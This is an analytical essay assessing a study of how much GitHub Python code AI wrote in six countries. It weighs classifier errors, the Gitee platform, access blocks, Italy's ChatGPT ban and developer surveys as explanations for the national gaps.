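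In the invented example, halving the false positive rate to 0.04 would raise the estimate from 12% to 16%. Also changing the true positive rate to 0.60 would raise it to 25%, close to the American 29%. So two errors that both lower the estimate could together produce most of the gap, though neither could alone.

The type of project may also affect the classifier's accuracy. MBZUAI's *Can we tell when AI wrote that code?* describes Droid, a detection project at the university, which is in Abu Dhabi and specializes in AI. A detector trained only on algorithmic problems did worse on general open-source code and research code, and the reverse was also true. Daniotti and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by taking their human-written examples from GitHub. But if student exercises make up more of the Python code from India than from Germany, for example, the classifier's error rates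 could still differ between the two countries, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

The Droid project also included AI-written code that imitated human code, and the commercial detector GPTZero caught only about 10% of it. Few open-source programmers have a reason to disguise AI-written code, although those who use a blocked service may have more reason to.

How programmers use AI could have a similar effect. A programmer who uses autocomplete writes part of each function, and the classifier may label the mixed code as either human or AI. If it tends to label mixed code as human, a country where autocomplete is popular will appear to use less AI than one where people paste whole functions from a chat window.

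*From Tokens to Files* (2026), which presents another detector, reports false positive rates for human-written code from before AI assistance was widespread. The rate varied by programming language, and in the worst case it was about ten times the overall rate. The *Science* study avoids this problem by using only Python, but the result is a reason not to assume that one error rate fits every group. False alarms were also much more common for blocks and single lines than for whole files. A function is closer to a block, so the *Science* study's correction has to account for many false alarms.

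In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested a detector of ChatGPT use in scientific papers on texts from countries with and without legal access to ChatGPT. For papers from bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, they balanced the test set between the two groups. The detector classified 97% of the texts correctly, with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 2%. ZeroGPT, an off-the-shelf detector, got only 61% right on the same material, so one detector's good score doesn't show that another is accurate.

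A similar test for code would be fairly simple. The researchers could take functions that people in each of the six countries wrote in 2018, generate AI versions with both American and Chinese models, and calculate a separate pair of error rates for each country.

### What code from 2019 and 2020 can reveal

The study's data from 2019 and 2020 provide a check on false positives. Hardly anyone then had an AI tool that could write useful functions, so nearly everything the classifier flagged in those years must be a false positive. If false positives are equally common in every country, the corrected AI share for those years should be close to zero in all six.

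Any departure from zero would show the size of the error. With the invented rates, if the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of a country's human-written functions instead of 8%, the country's estimated AI share for 2019 would be (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.82, or about 5%. If it wrongly flagged only 4%, the estimate would be about −5%. Researchers could then put the country's own false positive rate into the formula and recalculate its share for 2024.

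The American AI share in 2020 is evidence against false alarms as the sole cause of the American lead over China. For false alarms alone to produce that lead, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about 24% of human-written American functions. The American share in 2020 would then have been about 19%, rather than the 0% that Daniotti and colleagues reported.

For the other five countries, the preprint shows the early values only as points on a chart, but anyone can do the check with the yearly estimates in the replication files. A clearly negative value for China in 2019 or 2020 would mean that its later estimated share is too low. Even if the classifier never wrongly flagged a Chinese function, the estimate in the example would be 0.18 / 0.90, or 20%, which is still nine points below the American share.

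The preprint reports two other checks that use code from before 2022. In the first, the researchers calculated the AI share for 2019 by developers' experience. The results all lie between −4% and 8%, so false alarms did not differ enormously between newcomers and veterans. In the second, they found no statistically significant link between a developer's false alarms before 2022 and how much that developer produced, though one result was borderline. Both checks cover only American developers, so they don't show whether the errors differ by country.

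Old code also can't show how much AI-written code the classifier misses, because almost none of it was written by AI. Programmers who read AI-written code every day may also have started to write like it since 2020, and the classifier would then flag more of their own work. This would inflate the estimates most where people use AI most, and so exaggerate the American lead.

### Gitee and missing locations

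Many Chinese programmers also use Gitee, a Chinese platform for storing and sharing code. Daniotti and colleagues concede that this creates "some additional risk" of distorting the estimate for China, but they don't say by how much or in which direction.

The 12% figure could be too high or too low for China as a whole. GitHub is an American site where much of the discussion is in English, so Chinese programmers who use it may have better English than those who use only Gitee, and more practice at getting around internet restrictions. If so, they would find it easier to use ChatGPT, and 12% would be too high. But Gitee users may rely more on Chinese AI tools, which they can use freely, and that could make 12% too low.

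Leaving out Gitee probably shifts the Chinese estimate by a few points, rather than the 17 that separate it from the US figure. For a rough calculation, suppose that half of China's open-source Python functions are on Gitee (an invented proportion). AI would then have to write 46% of the functions there for China's figure to match the United States' 29%. If the share on Gitee were 20%, the same as India's, China's figure would rise from 12% to 16%. If it were zero, the figure would fall to 6%.

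The authors raise no similar concern about Russia. They don't compare Chinese or Russian GitHub users with programmers in those countries who don't use the site, so the size of this bias is unknown for both.

Location errors are less likely to distort the ranking, because they usually make countries look more alike. Suppose people living in the United States wrote 10% of the functions in the Chinese sample, and AI wrote 29% of those. For the sample to average 12%, the AI share among the remaining functions would have to be about 10%. The true gap between the countries would then be about 19 points, rather than the measured 17.

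Missing locations could distort the results more. A Chinese programmer who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN might not name a country, or might name a different one. If many people did this, the sample would lose some of China's heaviest AI users, and the estimate for China would be too low. The preprint's comparison with IP addresses can't rule this out.

### Company code and other languages

The study leaves out the private code that programmers write for their employers. Daniotti and colleagues argue that open-source code is economically important because most commercial software depends on it, and that GitHub has close ties to professional work. These are good reasons to study public code, but they don't show that AI writes a similar share of private code in each country.

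The gap on GitHub might not match the gap in company code. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues write that sanctions are not a strong barrier to individuals who want to use an LLM, but may have more effect on coding inside firms. A Russian programmer might then use ChatGPT for a hobby project but not at work, which would make the gap in company code larger than the one on GitHub. Chinese companies could narrow their gap by giving staff domestic tools.

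Because the study covers only Python, differences in the mix of programming languages between countries can't affect the result. But the gaps for all code could be different. In an extreme case, if Python made up 17% of code in both the United States and China, and AI wrote the same share of all other code in both countries, the gap for all code would be only about three points. Such a sharp difference between languages seems unlikely, since someone who can use an AI tool for Python can generally use it for Java too.

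The American share matches claims by Microsoft and Amazon, and the authors treat this match as evidence that their results apply more widely. The *Science* version names Amazon where the preprint named Google, but the preprint's link for Google led to a *New York Times* article about Amazon.

The comparison is rough. It relies on press reports from April and May 2025, several months after the study's data end. Both companies sell AI tools, employ programmers in many countries and use many languages besides Python. They may also count AI-written code differently, for instance by lines instead of functions.

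Even an exact match with Microsoft's and Amazon's figures would support only the US estimate, because a classifier that worked perfectly on American code but missed half of China's AI-written code would match those figures just as well.

### New and experienced developers

Two countries can have different AI shares even if similar programmers in both use AI equally, because one country may have more beginners. If the American pattern held everywhere (37% for newcomers to GitHub and 27% for the most experienced users), a country with only newcomers would be ten points above one with only the most experienced users. Real populations differ much less, so experience can explain only a small part of China's 17-point gap. Chinese GitHub users would also have to be more experienced than American ones, which would be unexpected. The mix of men and women should matter even less, since both use AI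 about equally in the American data.

Developers in India have probably been on GitHub for less time than those in the United States. India's number of developers on GitHub more than quadrupled in five years, so at least three-quarters of them joined during that time. The first preprint estimates American AI use separately for each year of experience. On a simple average of these estimates, the AI share is almost six percentage points higher for developers with less than five years on GitHub than for the rest.

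Suppose that 75% of Indian developers and 40% of American ones are in the newer group (the American figure is invented). With the American mix of experience, India's AI share would be about 18% instead of 20%, and the American lead would be about 11 points instead of nine. India's larger share of newer developers thus makes the gap look smaller than it would be between equally experienced developers.

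This adjustment is uncertain because it measures experience as years since a person's first activity on GitHub. A programmer who spent ten years on Gitee before joining would count as a newcomer. In the preprint's American data, experience explains less than 1% of the differences in AI use between individual developers, although much of the rest is noise from estimates based on only a few functions. The reported figures for AI use by experience cover only the United States, and the pattern in India could be weaker, for instance if beginners there are less able to pay for AI tools.

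## Blocked access as an explanation

If the low AI shares in China and Russia aren't mainly measurement errors, the obvious explanation is that programmers there used AI less because they had trouble getting access to it. Daniotti and colleagues give this explanation in one sentence of their *Science* paper. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes Claude) block access from both countries, and censorship limits local use, although many people get around it with VPNs.

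The Science study calls the providers' blocks a difference in supply and censorship a difference in demand. "Demand" is an odd word here, because a Chinese programmer behind a government firewall may want ChatGPT as much as anyone. It probably refers to restrictions imposed by the user's country rather than by the seller. The study says only that these restrictions "may" be the reason, and doesn't test this. Its main text gives no reason for the lower shares in Germany, France and India.

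### A different explanation in the preprint

In the first preprint, Daniotti and colleagues wrote that the American lead might be due to regulation or sanctions. For regulation, they cited two studies of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR might help explain why Germany and France trail the United States, but India, Russia and China are outside the EU and have even lower AI shares.

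The other suggestion, that sanctions hold back firms more than individuals, didn't fit the study's data from public code very well. The word "sanctions" was also imprecise, because governments impose sanctions and OpenAI keeps its own list of supported countries.

The published explanation is more accurate about who does the blocking, but it drops the statement that individuals can easily get around the barriers and keeps only the remark about VPNs. On this point, both versions cite *Where there's a will there's a way*, which found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was prohibited. That finding is some of the best evidence against the explanation.

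### What was closed, and to whom

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia between its launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. According to *Where there's a will there's a way*, people needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country to create an account for the early versions. OpenAI also closed off both countries from its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests directly to a model. It kept detecting requests from China, where some developers had evidently been getting through, so in July 2024 it took further steps to block API traffic from unsupported countries.

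China added restrictions of its own. In 2023 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that China had told big technology companies not to offer ChatGPT services.

Some American tools also reached Europe late. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a study of Italy's temporary ChatGPT ban, gives the European launch dates of Claude and of Google's chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini).

| Tool | China and Russia | Germany and France |
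|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | closed | open from November 2022 |
| OpenAI's API | closed, with stricter blocking from July 2024 | open |
| Bard, later Gemini | closed | open from July 2023 |
| Claude | closed | open from May 2024 |

The table omits GitHub Copilot because OpenAI's list of countries doesn't determine who can use it. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, runs Copilot as a separate service. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) notes that Copilot kept working in Italy when the country lost access to ChatGPT in 2023. Daniotti and colleagues don't mention Copilot in their explanation for China and Russia. To the extent that programmers in those countries could use it, the blocks cut them off from only some of the AI tools that Americans had.

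Payment was a separate obstacle, especially in Russia. Visa and Mastercard suspended operations there in March 2022, so cards from Russian banks no longer worked for foreign subscriptions. Copilot became a paid product for most users three months later, and from March 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT to paying subscribers. A Russian programmer with a VPN could reach the free version of ChatGPT, but needed a foreign card or a middleman to get GPT-4.

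Programmers in both countries also had domestic tools. Chinese researchers had built CodeGeeX, a model for writing code, before ChatGPT came out. The internet company Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to the public at the end of August. Late that year, Alibaba introduced a coding assistant, Tongyi Lingma, and DeepSeek released the model DeepSeek Coder. In Russia, the bank Sber introduced its assistant GigaCode in 2023.

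Chinese programmers had legal AI tools throughout 2024, though the strongest Chinese models came later. The blocks could have kept China's AI share low that year only if the domestic tools were a poor substitute or too few programmers used them.

### How scientists got around the blocks

The best evidence on whether the blocks kept people out comes from scientific preprints. For *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the abstracts of about 340,000 preprints. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals.

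By August 2023, the classifier found signs of ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries with legal access. After adjusting for field and month, use over the whole period was higher in countries without legal access, by 7.9 percentage points among preprints in biology and medicine and by 2.2 points on arXiv, a preprint site for subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science. Different false alarm rates can't explain this, because before ChatGPT existed, the classifier flagged 2% to 3% of preprints from countries that would later lack access and 2% to 4% of those from the others.

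Domestic chatbots are also an unlikely explanation, since the gap appeared before Ernie Bot opened to the public. But in the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it was the only major public chatbot, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of countries. The blocks may have delayed some people slightly, or scientists everywhere may have needed time to start using ChatGPT.

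Chinese scientists may have had more use for ChatGPT because they have to publish in a foreign language, in which case their use could have been even higher without the blocks. To check this, the researchers compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was again 2.2 points higher in the countries without access. This makes it less likely that the blocks had a large effect, although China and South Korea differ in many ways besides access to ChatGPT.

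The researchers had no direct data on how people gained access, but they describe a market in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers, which relay requests through a permitted location. Programmers would presumably find these at least as easy to use as biologists did.

However, this result is closer to an adoption rate than to an AI share, so it doesn't transfer directly to code. A scientist who borrows a colleague's account for ten minutes to polish an abstract counts as much in this study as one who uses ChatGPT all day. An unreliable connection could therefore keep the AI share of code low even if the number of users stayed high. This would reconcile the two studies, but neither measured how often people in China used ChatGPT.

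### Questions on Stack Overflow

A study co-written by Johannes Wachs of the *Science* team supports the opposite conclusion. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) expected that people who could ask ChatGPT would ask fewer questions in public. They counted weekly posts on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers, from January 2022 to May 2023. They compared these with posts on four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less: the Russian version of Stack Overflow, a Chinese site for programmers called Segmentfault, and two mathematics sites. They included the mathematics sites because ChatGPT was still bad at advanced mathematics.

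Activity on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, and the relative drop had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. If programmers in Russia and China had switched to ChatGPT as quickly as everyone else, their sites should have lost posts at a similar rate.

This is indirect evidence that the blocks slowed programmers down, and it is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the Russian and Chinese sites because they assumed access was limited there, but they acknowledge that they couldn't observe how limited it was. The result also holds without those two sites, so much of the 25% reflects a comparison with mathematics forums. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted posting in 2022. In addition, a Russian programmer who used ChatGPT instead of the English-language Stack Overflow would have added to the drop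 on that site, not on the Russian one.

The comparison also stops a year and a half before the end of the *Science* data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend it, partly because better models, including ones available in Russia and China, had since spread. By their reasoning, the blocks should have mattered less in 2024 than in early 2023.

Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, used GitHub's statistics to compare 120 countries where ChatGPT was available at launch with 27 where it wasn't. The countries with access gained more code uploads, projects and active developers per 100,000 people. But the data end in March 2023, four months after the launch. A chatbot seems unlikely to change the number of active developers so quickly, so some of the difference may have other causes.

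### Italy's four-week ban

Countries differ in many ways besides access to AI tools, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of blocked access. A temporary ban in Italy came closer to an experiment. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users there until 28 April. Two research teams compared the activity of GitHub users in Italy and nearby countries before and after the ban, and reached different conclusions.

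Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published first results within weeks in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, using data on about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of their software on a given day fell by about half. The drop lasted two working days, and they found no significant change in total activity.

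They also looked for signs that Italians were evading the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the expected level on a scale from 0 to 100, and the increase faded over the next three days. During that week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. They concluded that output dipped because people were busy looking for a way around the ban.

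A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with one that covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, and only small declines in their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two working days of the ban. The authors suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down.

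The later paper still covers only four working days before the ban and four after it. Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. They found that the number of commits, new projects and pull requests in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to normal afterward. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the others. So the two teams disagree about whether beginners did better or worse without ChatGPT.

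The 6.4% decline is an average over four weeks with quite different results. Output was about 8% lower in the first week and 7% lower in the fourth, but the declines in the second and third weeks were small and not statistically significant. In two earlier weeks, Italian output had differed by about 6% from its level in the last week before the ban, a difference that was also not statistically significant. The estimate for the whole ban is more reliable than those for single weeks, but these swings are a reason to treat the 6.4% as approximate.

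The 6.4% loss is also hard to reconcile with the *Science* study's estimate of how much AI raises output. Together they would imply that AI had been writing more than half of Italy's functions in early 2023, and the true share must have been far lower. Perhaps ChatGPT helped in ways that a count of AI-written functions would not include, such as explaining an error message, or perhaps the study's estimate is too low. Some of the loss may also have come from the disruption itself.

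None of these studies measured how much code AI wrote, so they can't show how the ban affected AI's share of Italian code. They suggest that a block can cause some disruption at first and that many people quickly look for a way around it. It is unclear whether a permanent block would have more or less effect. Programmers in China have more reason than Italians did to set up a lasting workaround, but their government restricts the internet much more heavily.

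### How much of the gaps blocked access could explain

Germany, France and India had largely the same tools as the United States, so blocked access can't explain why their published AI shares were five to nine points lower.

The late arrival of Bard and Claude in Europe may have made a small difference. Between June 2023 and June 2024, ChatGPT accounted for about 90% of Google searches for LLMs, according to *Where there's a will there's a way*. If AI-written code in the United States was divided the same way, other models accounted for about three of the 29 points. Germany and France would have lost all three points only if they had never received those models and nobody there had used ChatGPT instead, but both Bard and Claude were available there by mid-2024.

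These three countries also give a rough idea of how high the AI share in China and Russia might have been without the blocks. China's share would have been eight points higher if it had matched India's 20%, and 12 points higher if it had matched the 24% of the leading European country. Blocks could then explain eight to 12 of the 17 points between China and the United States. For Russia, the same calculation gives five to nine of 14 points. The rest of each gap would need another explanation, as do the gaps between the United States and India or Germany.

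These comparisons avoid the timing problem with the American figure because the study treated the other five countries the same way. With the larger timing correction, China's whole gap would be only 13 points, and blocked access could explain most of it.

But eight to 12 points is closer to a maximum than to an estimate, because other differences between China and India or Europe could explain part of the gap. Any AI-written code that the classifier missed in China would also account for part of it.

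The effects of blocks and censorship are hard to separate with only two countries, China and Russia. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to both, and China restricted it further, so if censorship matters, one would expect a lower share of AI-written code in China than in Russia. China's share is lower, but only by three percentage points. Some of that difference could be due to chance, and Russia had its own problem with payments.

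The dates could provide a better test. If the blocks on ChatGPT were the main cause, China and Russia should have kept roughly level with the other countries until late 2022 and fallen behind afterward. The study's yearly estimates allow a rough check, but AI shares were so low in 2022 that a gap would be hard to see. OpenAI's tighter blocking in July 2024 would allow a sharper test, but the replication files don't include the month for Chinese functions.

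### Whether the United States leads because the models are American

In the press release from the Complexity Science Hub, Wachs says it is "no surprise" that the United States leads, because "that's where the leading LLMs come from". Most programmers in 2024 did use American models, but that doesn't explain why Americans would use them more than Germans, since anyone in Germany could open ChatGPT in a browser from the week it launched.

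A model's origin could matter because American companies may release products at home first, as with Bard and Claude, and may design and advertise them mainly for Americans. Their employees may also adopt them early. An early start probably contributed little by itself, since the American lead in 2022 was at most five points.

English may also be part of the advantage, since these models were trained on more English text than German or French. But many programmers in India work in English, and India's AI share was lower than Germany's or France's.

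The other countries don't fit Wachs's remark very well either. China had the strongest AI industry outside the United States but the lowest AI share of the six. France and Germany had almost identical AI shares, although France has Mistral and Germany has no LLM developer of similar standing. Having a strong AI company at home clearly wasn't enough to put a country ahead in 2024.

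## What surveys of developers and firms say

Germany, France and India had open access to American AI tools, so their lower AI shares need another explanation. Surveys may help explain them, because several companies have asked developers whether they use AI, whether they trust it and whether their employers allow it.

These surveys don't match the ranking in the *Science* study. In a 2023 survey, India ranked first among the four open-access countries and the United States ranked last. In a 2026 survey, Chinese developers were about twice as likely as Europeans to say that AI agents wrote more than 80% of their code. The Indian result is fairly easy to reconcile with the study's code count, but the Chinese result is harder to reconcile.

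### India's lead among users

Stack Overflow runs a large survey of programmers every year. It first asked in 2023 whether they currently used AI tools in their development process. Stack Overflow (2023) published the answers of professional developers in ten countries, including four of the six in the *Science* study.

The table shows these adoption rates alongside the AI shares, in percent. The trust figures come from Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), which reports on a survey with over 49,000 responses. The employer figures come from GitHub's *Survey* (2024) and heise online's news report on it, *AI developer tools*.

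| Country | AI share, end of 2024 | Use AI tools, 2023 | Trust AI output, 2025 | Employer encourages or allows AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 | 39 | 28 | 88 |
| Germany | 23–24 | 41 | 22 | 59 |
| France | 23–24 | 40 | 25 | no figure |
| India | 20 | 46 | 56 | 79 |

The United States, Germany and France are too close together in the 2023 survey for their order to mean much. India's lead is larger, but it may only reflect younger respondents. Across all countries, 51% of professionals with one to five years of experience used AI, compared with 30% of those with more than 20 years. In an invented example, half of the Indian respondents have one to five years of experience and half have six to ten, while the Americans are spread evenly over all five experience groups from one year upward. Applying the worldwide rate for each group gives about 47% for India and 40% for the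 United States, almost exactly the gap in the survey.

The survey also came a year and a half before the end of the *Science* data. Another 37.5% of Indian professionals planned to start using AI soon, compared with about 25% of Americans. This fits the study's finding that India lagged at first and then rose quickly.

A newer ranking of countries by adoption rate would be more useful. AI use among all respondents rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The company's 2025 announcement compares countries by trust but not by use. However, the company publishes each respondent's anonymous answers, so anyone can calculate the national rates.

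Comparing Stack Overflow's 2026 survey results with those of earlier years takes some care because the questions changed. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the survey began asking about use "at work", had people tick the kinds of tool they used, and stopped asking whether they were developers by profession.

### Many light users or fewer heavy ones

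India can have both the highest adoption rate and the lowest AI share of these four countries because the adoption rate doesn't measure how much of their code developers write with AI. If everyone writes the same amount of code, the AI share is the fraction of developers who use AI multiplied by the fraction of their code that it writes. If 80% of developers use AI for 15% of their code, the AI share is 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%. If only 50% use it, but for half of their code, the share is 25%.

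India in 2023 may have resembled the first country, with many people trying ChatGPT and few relying on it. The survey can't confirm this because Stack Overflow did not ask how much code the tools wrote.

The adoption rate is even less informative once almost everyone has tried AI. GitHub surveyed 2,000 people on software teams, 500 each in the United States, Germany, India and Brazil, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. The proportion who had tried AI coding tools at work was 97% in GitHub's *2024 Developer Survey Germany* (2024) and 99% in both *2024 Developer Survey India* (2024) and *2024 Developer Survey United States* (2024). With rates this close, any difference between such workforces in the share of code written by AI would have to come from how heavily people use the tools. GitHub deliberately did not ask how often respondents used them.

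Another of its questions comes closer to measuring the amount of use. In the United States, 92% said their organizations used AI to generate test cases (small checks that a program works) at least sometimes. The figure was about 75% in India, according to Fortune India, and 65% in Germany. The United States leads, as it does in the *Science* study, but India ranks above Germany, the reverse of their order in that study. With 500 people in each country, chance would not normally produce a ten-point gap between India and Germany.

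### China ahead of Europe

JetBrains, which makes programming software, has asked the question closest to what the *Science* study measured. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), it asked more than 15,000 professional developers what percentage of the code they produced for work in the previous month came entirely from AI agents, how much they wrote with some AI assistance, and how much they wrote without any.

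In China, Japan and South Korea, between 32% and 35% of developers said agents wrote more than 80% of their code, compared with about 16% in Europe, including Britain. JetBrains' article gives no figure for the United States or India, so the result doesn't show whether China has passed either of them. But it conflicts with the earlier ranking, which had Europe ahead of China.

If at least 32% of Chinese respondents got more than 80% of their code from agents, then agents wrote at least 26% of the average respondent's code, even if the other respondents got none from agents. That is more than twice the *Science* study's 12%, even without counting code that people wrote with AI assistance.

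Both figures could still be right. JetBrains ran its survey between May and July 2026, at least 16 months after the *Science* data end, and coding agents had become common in between. The survey also asked about code written for work, which is mostly absent from GitHub's public projects. Without answers to the same question from 2024, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from change over time and how much from the *Science* study's estimate for China being too low.

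The choice of programming language probably matters less. Java is the main language of 60% of Chinese professionals, compared with 28% worldwide, according to JetBrains' *Insights Into China's Developer Landscape*. The Python-only count therefore misses most of what Chinese professionals write. But in the 2026 survey, Java and Python developers worldwide reported that agents wrote similar shares of their code, averaging between 48% and 51%. If the same was true in China in 2024, leaving out Java would not have changed China's measured AI share much.

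Figures for single products are a poor guide to national use. In JetBrains' 2025 survey, Chinese developers were less likely than developers worldwide to use GitHub Copilot (24% against 34%) but more likely to use the AI code editor Cursor (25% against 12%). The questionnaire also had a limited list of AI models and no space to add others, so users of an unlisted Chinese model could not report it.

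Product rankings also change quickly. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Cursor's use in China fell from 28% in January 2026 to 16% by the middle of the year. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached 47% of developers in the United States, compared with 39% worldwide. This US lead is for a single American product. Worldwide, 90% of professionals were using some coding agent at least weekly.

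None of these published comparisons has a separate figure for Russia to compare with the code count's 15%. JetBrains offers its survey in eight languages, but not in Russian. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025) lists 11 countries as separate regions, including the other five in the *Science* study, but groups Russia with other countries.

### Who answers, and what they admit

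Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so most of them still use the site. AI has made that group less representative. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited less for simple questions. Programmers who now ask AI everything may never see the survey, and it would miss more of them in the countries that use AI most.

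Stack Overflow warned in *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) that restrictions by local internet providers might cause problems for some users in China. Neither China nor Russia was among the ten countries with the most responses in 2025. Chinese developers who do answer the survey, like Chinese GitHub users, may be unusually good at getting around restrictions.

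JetBrains depends less on its own audience, but it has recruited differently in China. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports a survey from January 2026, which JetBrains advertised on Instagram in most places and on Zhihu, a Chinese media platform, in China. The advertisements did not mention AI, which should have reduced the bias toward enthusiasts. JetBrains weighted the answers by region, coding experience and familiarity with its products. If Zhihu users are keener on AI than other Chinese programmers with the same experience, this weighting can't correct for it. However, Japan and South Korea had equally high figures in the later survey, so recruitment in China is unlikely to explain the whole East Asian lead.

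Daniotti and colleagues warn about under-reporting of AI use, a bias that Ling, Kale and Imas have studied. A small amount of it could change the 2023 ranking. If about 15% of American users had hidden their use and every Indian user had been truthful, the two countries' true adoption rates would have been the same. An anonymous survey gives people less reason to hide their use, and use was nearly universal in GitHub's survey, so few respondents could have hidden it.

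By 2026, developers could easily be overstating the share of their code that agents write instead, especially when colleagues boast that agents write all of theirs. In JetBrains' survey, the average answers for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%, even after the company removed the least realistic responses. JetBrains attributes this partly to its broad answer categories. Scaling the three averages down to total 100% would cut the agents' share from 47% to 42%, which is far too small a correction to erase a twofold gap between East Asia and Europe.

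### What employers allow

Employer support differs much more between countries than adoption does. In GitHub's survey, 88% of American respondents said their companies encouraged or allowed AI coding tools, compared with 59% of Germans. Outright bans were most common in Germany, at 14%, while the other three countries averaged less than 10%.

Those bans could explain about three of the five or six percentage points between the United States and Germany. This estimate assumes that 5% of American developers worked under a ban (an invented figure), that nobody under a ban in either country used AI, and that developers without a ban used it equally in both. Americans without a ban would then need an AI share of 30.5% to reach the national 29%, and Germany's share would be 0.86 × 30.5%, or about 26%.

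Three points is a generous estimate, because many people use AI without their company's support. Of the German respondents, 97% had tried AI tools at work but only 59% reported support, so at least 38% had tried them without it. The equivalent figure for the United States is at least 11%. A lack of support evidently did not stop Germans from trying AI, though it may have kept them from using it all day.

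India fits this explanation less well. There, 79% of respondents said their companies encouraged or allowed AI, a larger share than in Germany, yet India's share of AI-written code was lower. About 40% of Indian respondents said their companies actively encouraged AI, at the top of the range for the four countries, so the American lead over India came from companies that allowed AI without encouraging it. Workplace rules may also have little effect on the *Science* figures, which exclude companies' private code.

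GitHub's German summary mentions EU laws on technology companies and generative AI alongside the low level of employer support. A connection between the two is plausible, but GitHub did not measure it. Privacy law, a works council or a careful legal department could each make a German company cautious about sending its code to an American service. A survey of French employers would help test the role of EU law, because France has the same EU rules. If French companies were as supportive as American ones, EU law would be a poor explanation for German caution.

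Surveys of whole firms are a weaker guide to programming because they cover AI in general. A company that forecasts its sales with machine learning can count as a user even if its programmers never use ChatGPT. Daniotti and colleagues compare their results with earlier work on firms' use of AI, a field that includes a 2023 comparison for the OECD by Calvino and Fontanelli. They caution that the levels aren't comparable with theirs, but note that both kinds of evidence show persistent gaps between countries. Because the firm surveys go back to before generative AI, some national differences in AI use are older than the tools in the *Science* study.

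### Trust, language and cost

Trust in AI tools is a poor general explanation for the differences between countries. In 2025, 56% of Indian respondents trusted AI tools, twice the American figure, but India's share of AI-written code in 2024 was nine points lower than America's. Having younger developers doesn't fully explain India's higher trust. In the 2023 survey, 55% of Indian professionals trusted the accuracy of AI output, compared with 47% of people worldwide with less than a year of experience, the most trusting experience group.

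Among the other three countries, trust was highest in the United States and lowest in Germany, which roughly fits their shares of AI-written code. But the differences are small, and trust may be a result of use as much as a cause, since people who rely on AI every day see more of its mistakes. Between 2023 and 2025, trust in the United States fell from about 38% to 28% (the first figure covers only professionals), while use in the survey as a whole rose steeply.

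Trust figures also depend heavily on the wording. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 87% of respondents had some trust in AI, which the company calls a huge increase. But the survey had replaced the old scale with new answers, and the most popular, chosen by 48%, was trusting AI when the output is easy to verify. Many people who distrusted AI on the old scale could truthfully choose that answer.

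In Stack Overflow's 2023 figures, adoption was slightly lower in English-speaking countries, which suggests that working in English was not a large advantage. The simple average was 40% for the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and 44% for Germany, France, Brazil, Poland and the Netherlands. But people who answer a survey on an English-language site probably read English well, which weakens this evidence. JetBrains' results are a better test because it surveys people in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The East Asian lead suggests that English was not a major barrier by 2026, though it could have been one when models were worse at other languages.

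Cost might explain India's position better. A subscription of $20 a month is 0.4% of a monthly salary of $5,000, but 2% of a salary of $1,000. A developer on the lower salary has more reason to stay with a free chatbot and use it only for difficult problems. This would produce many users but a modest share of AI-written code, as India seems to have had. But none of these surveys compares spending on AI tools with wages, so cost remains a possible explanation partly because it hasn't been tested.

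### Stated barriers and actual ones

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares a survey from May 2026 with one from the year before. The share of respondents who called cost a barrier to using agents fell from 53% to 38%. The share with strong concerns about accuracy fell from 57% to 47%, and the share with strong concerns about security fell from 56% to 44%. These figures reflect what people say holds them back, which doesn't settle which barriers matter.

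Judging by these answers, accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. But a developer who worries about accuracy can still use an agent all day and check everything it writes, while one who can't afford the subscription doesn't use it at all. The figures also combine all countries and cover agents rather than the autocomplete and chat tools of 2024.

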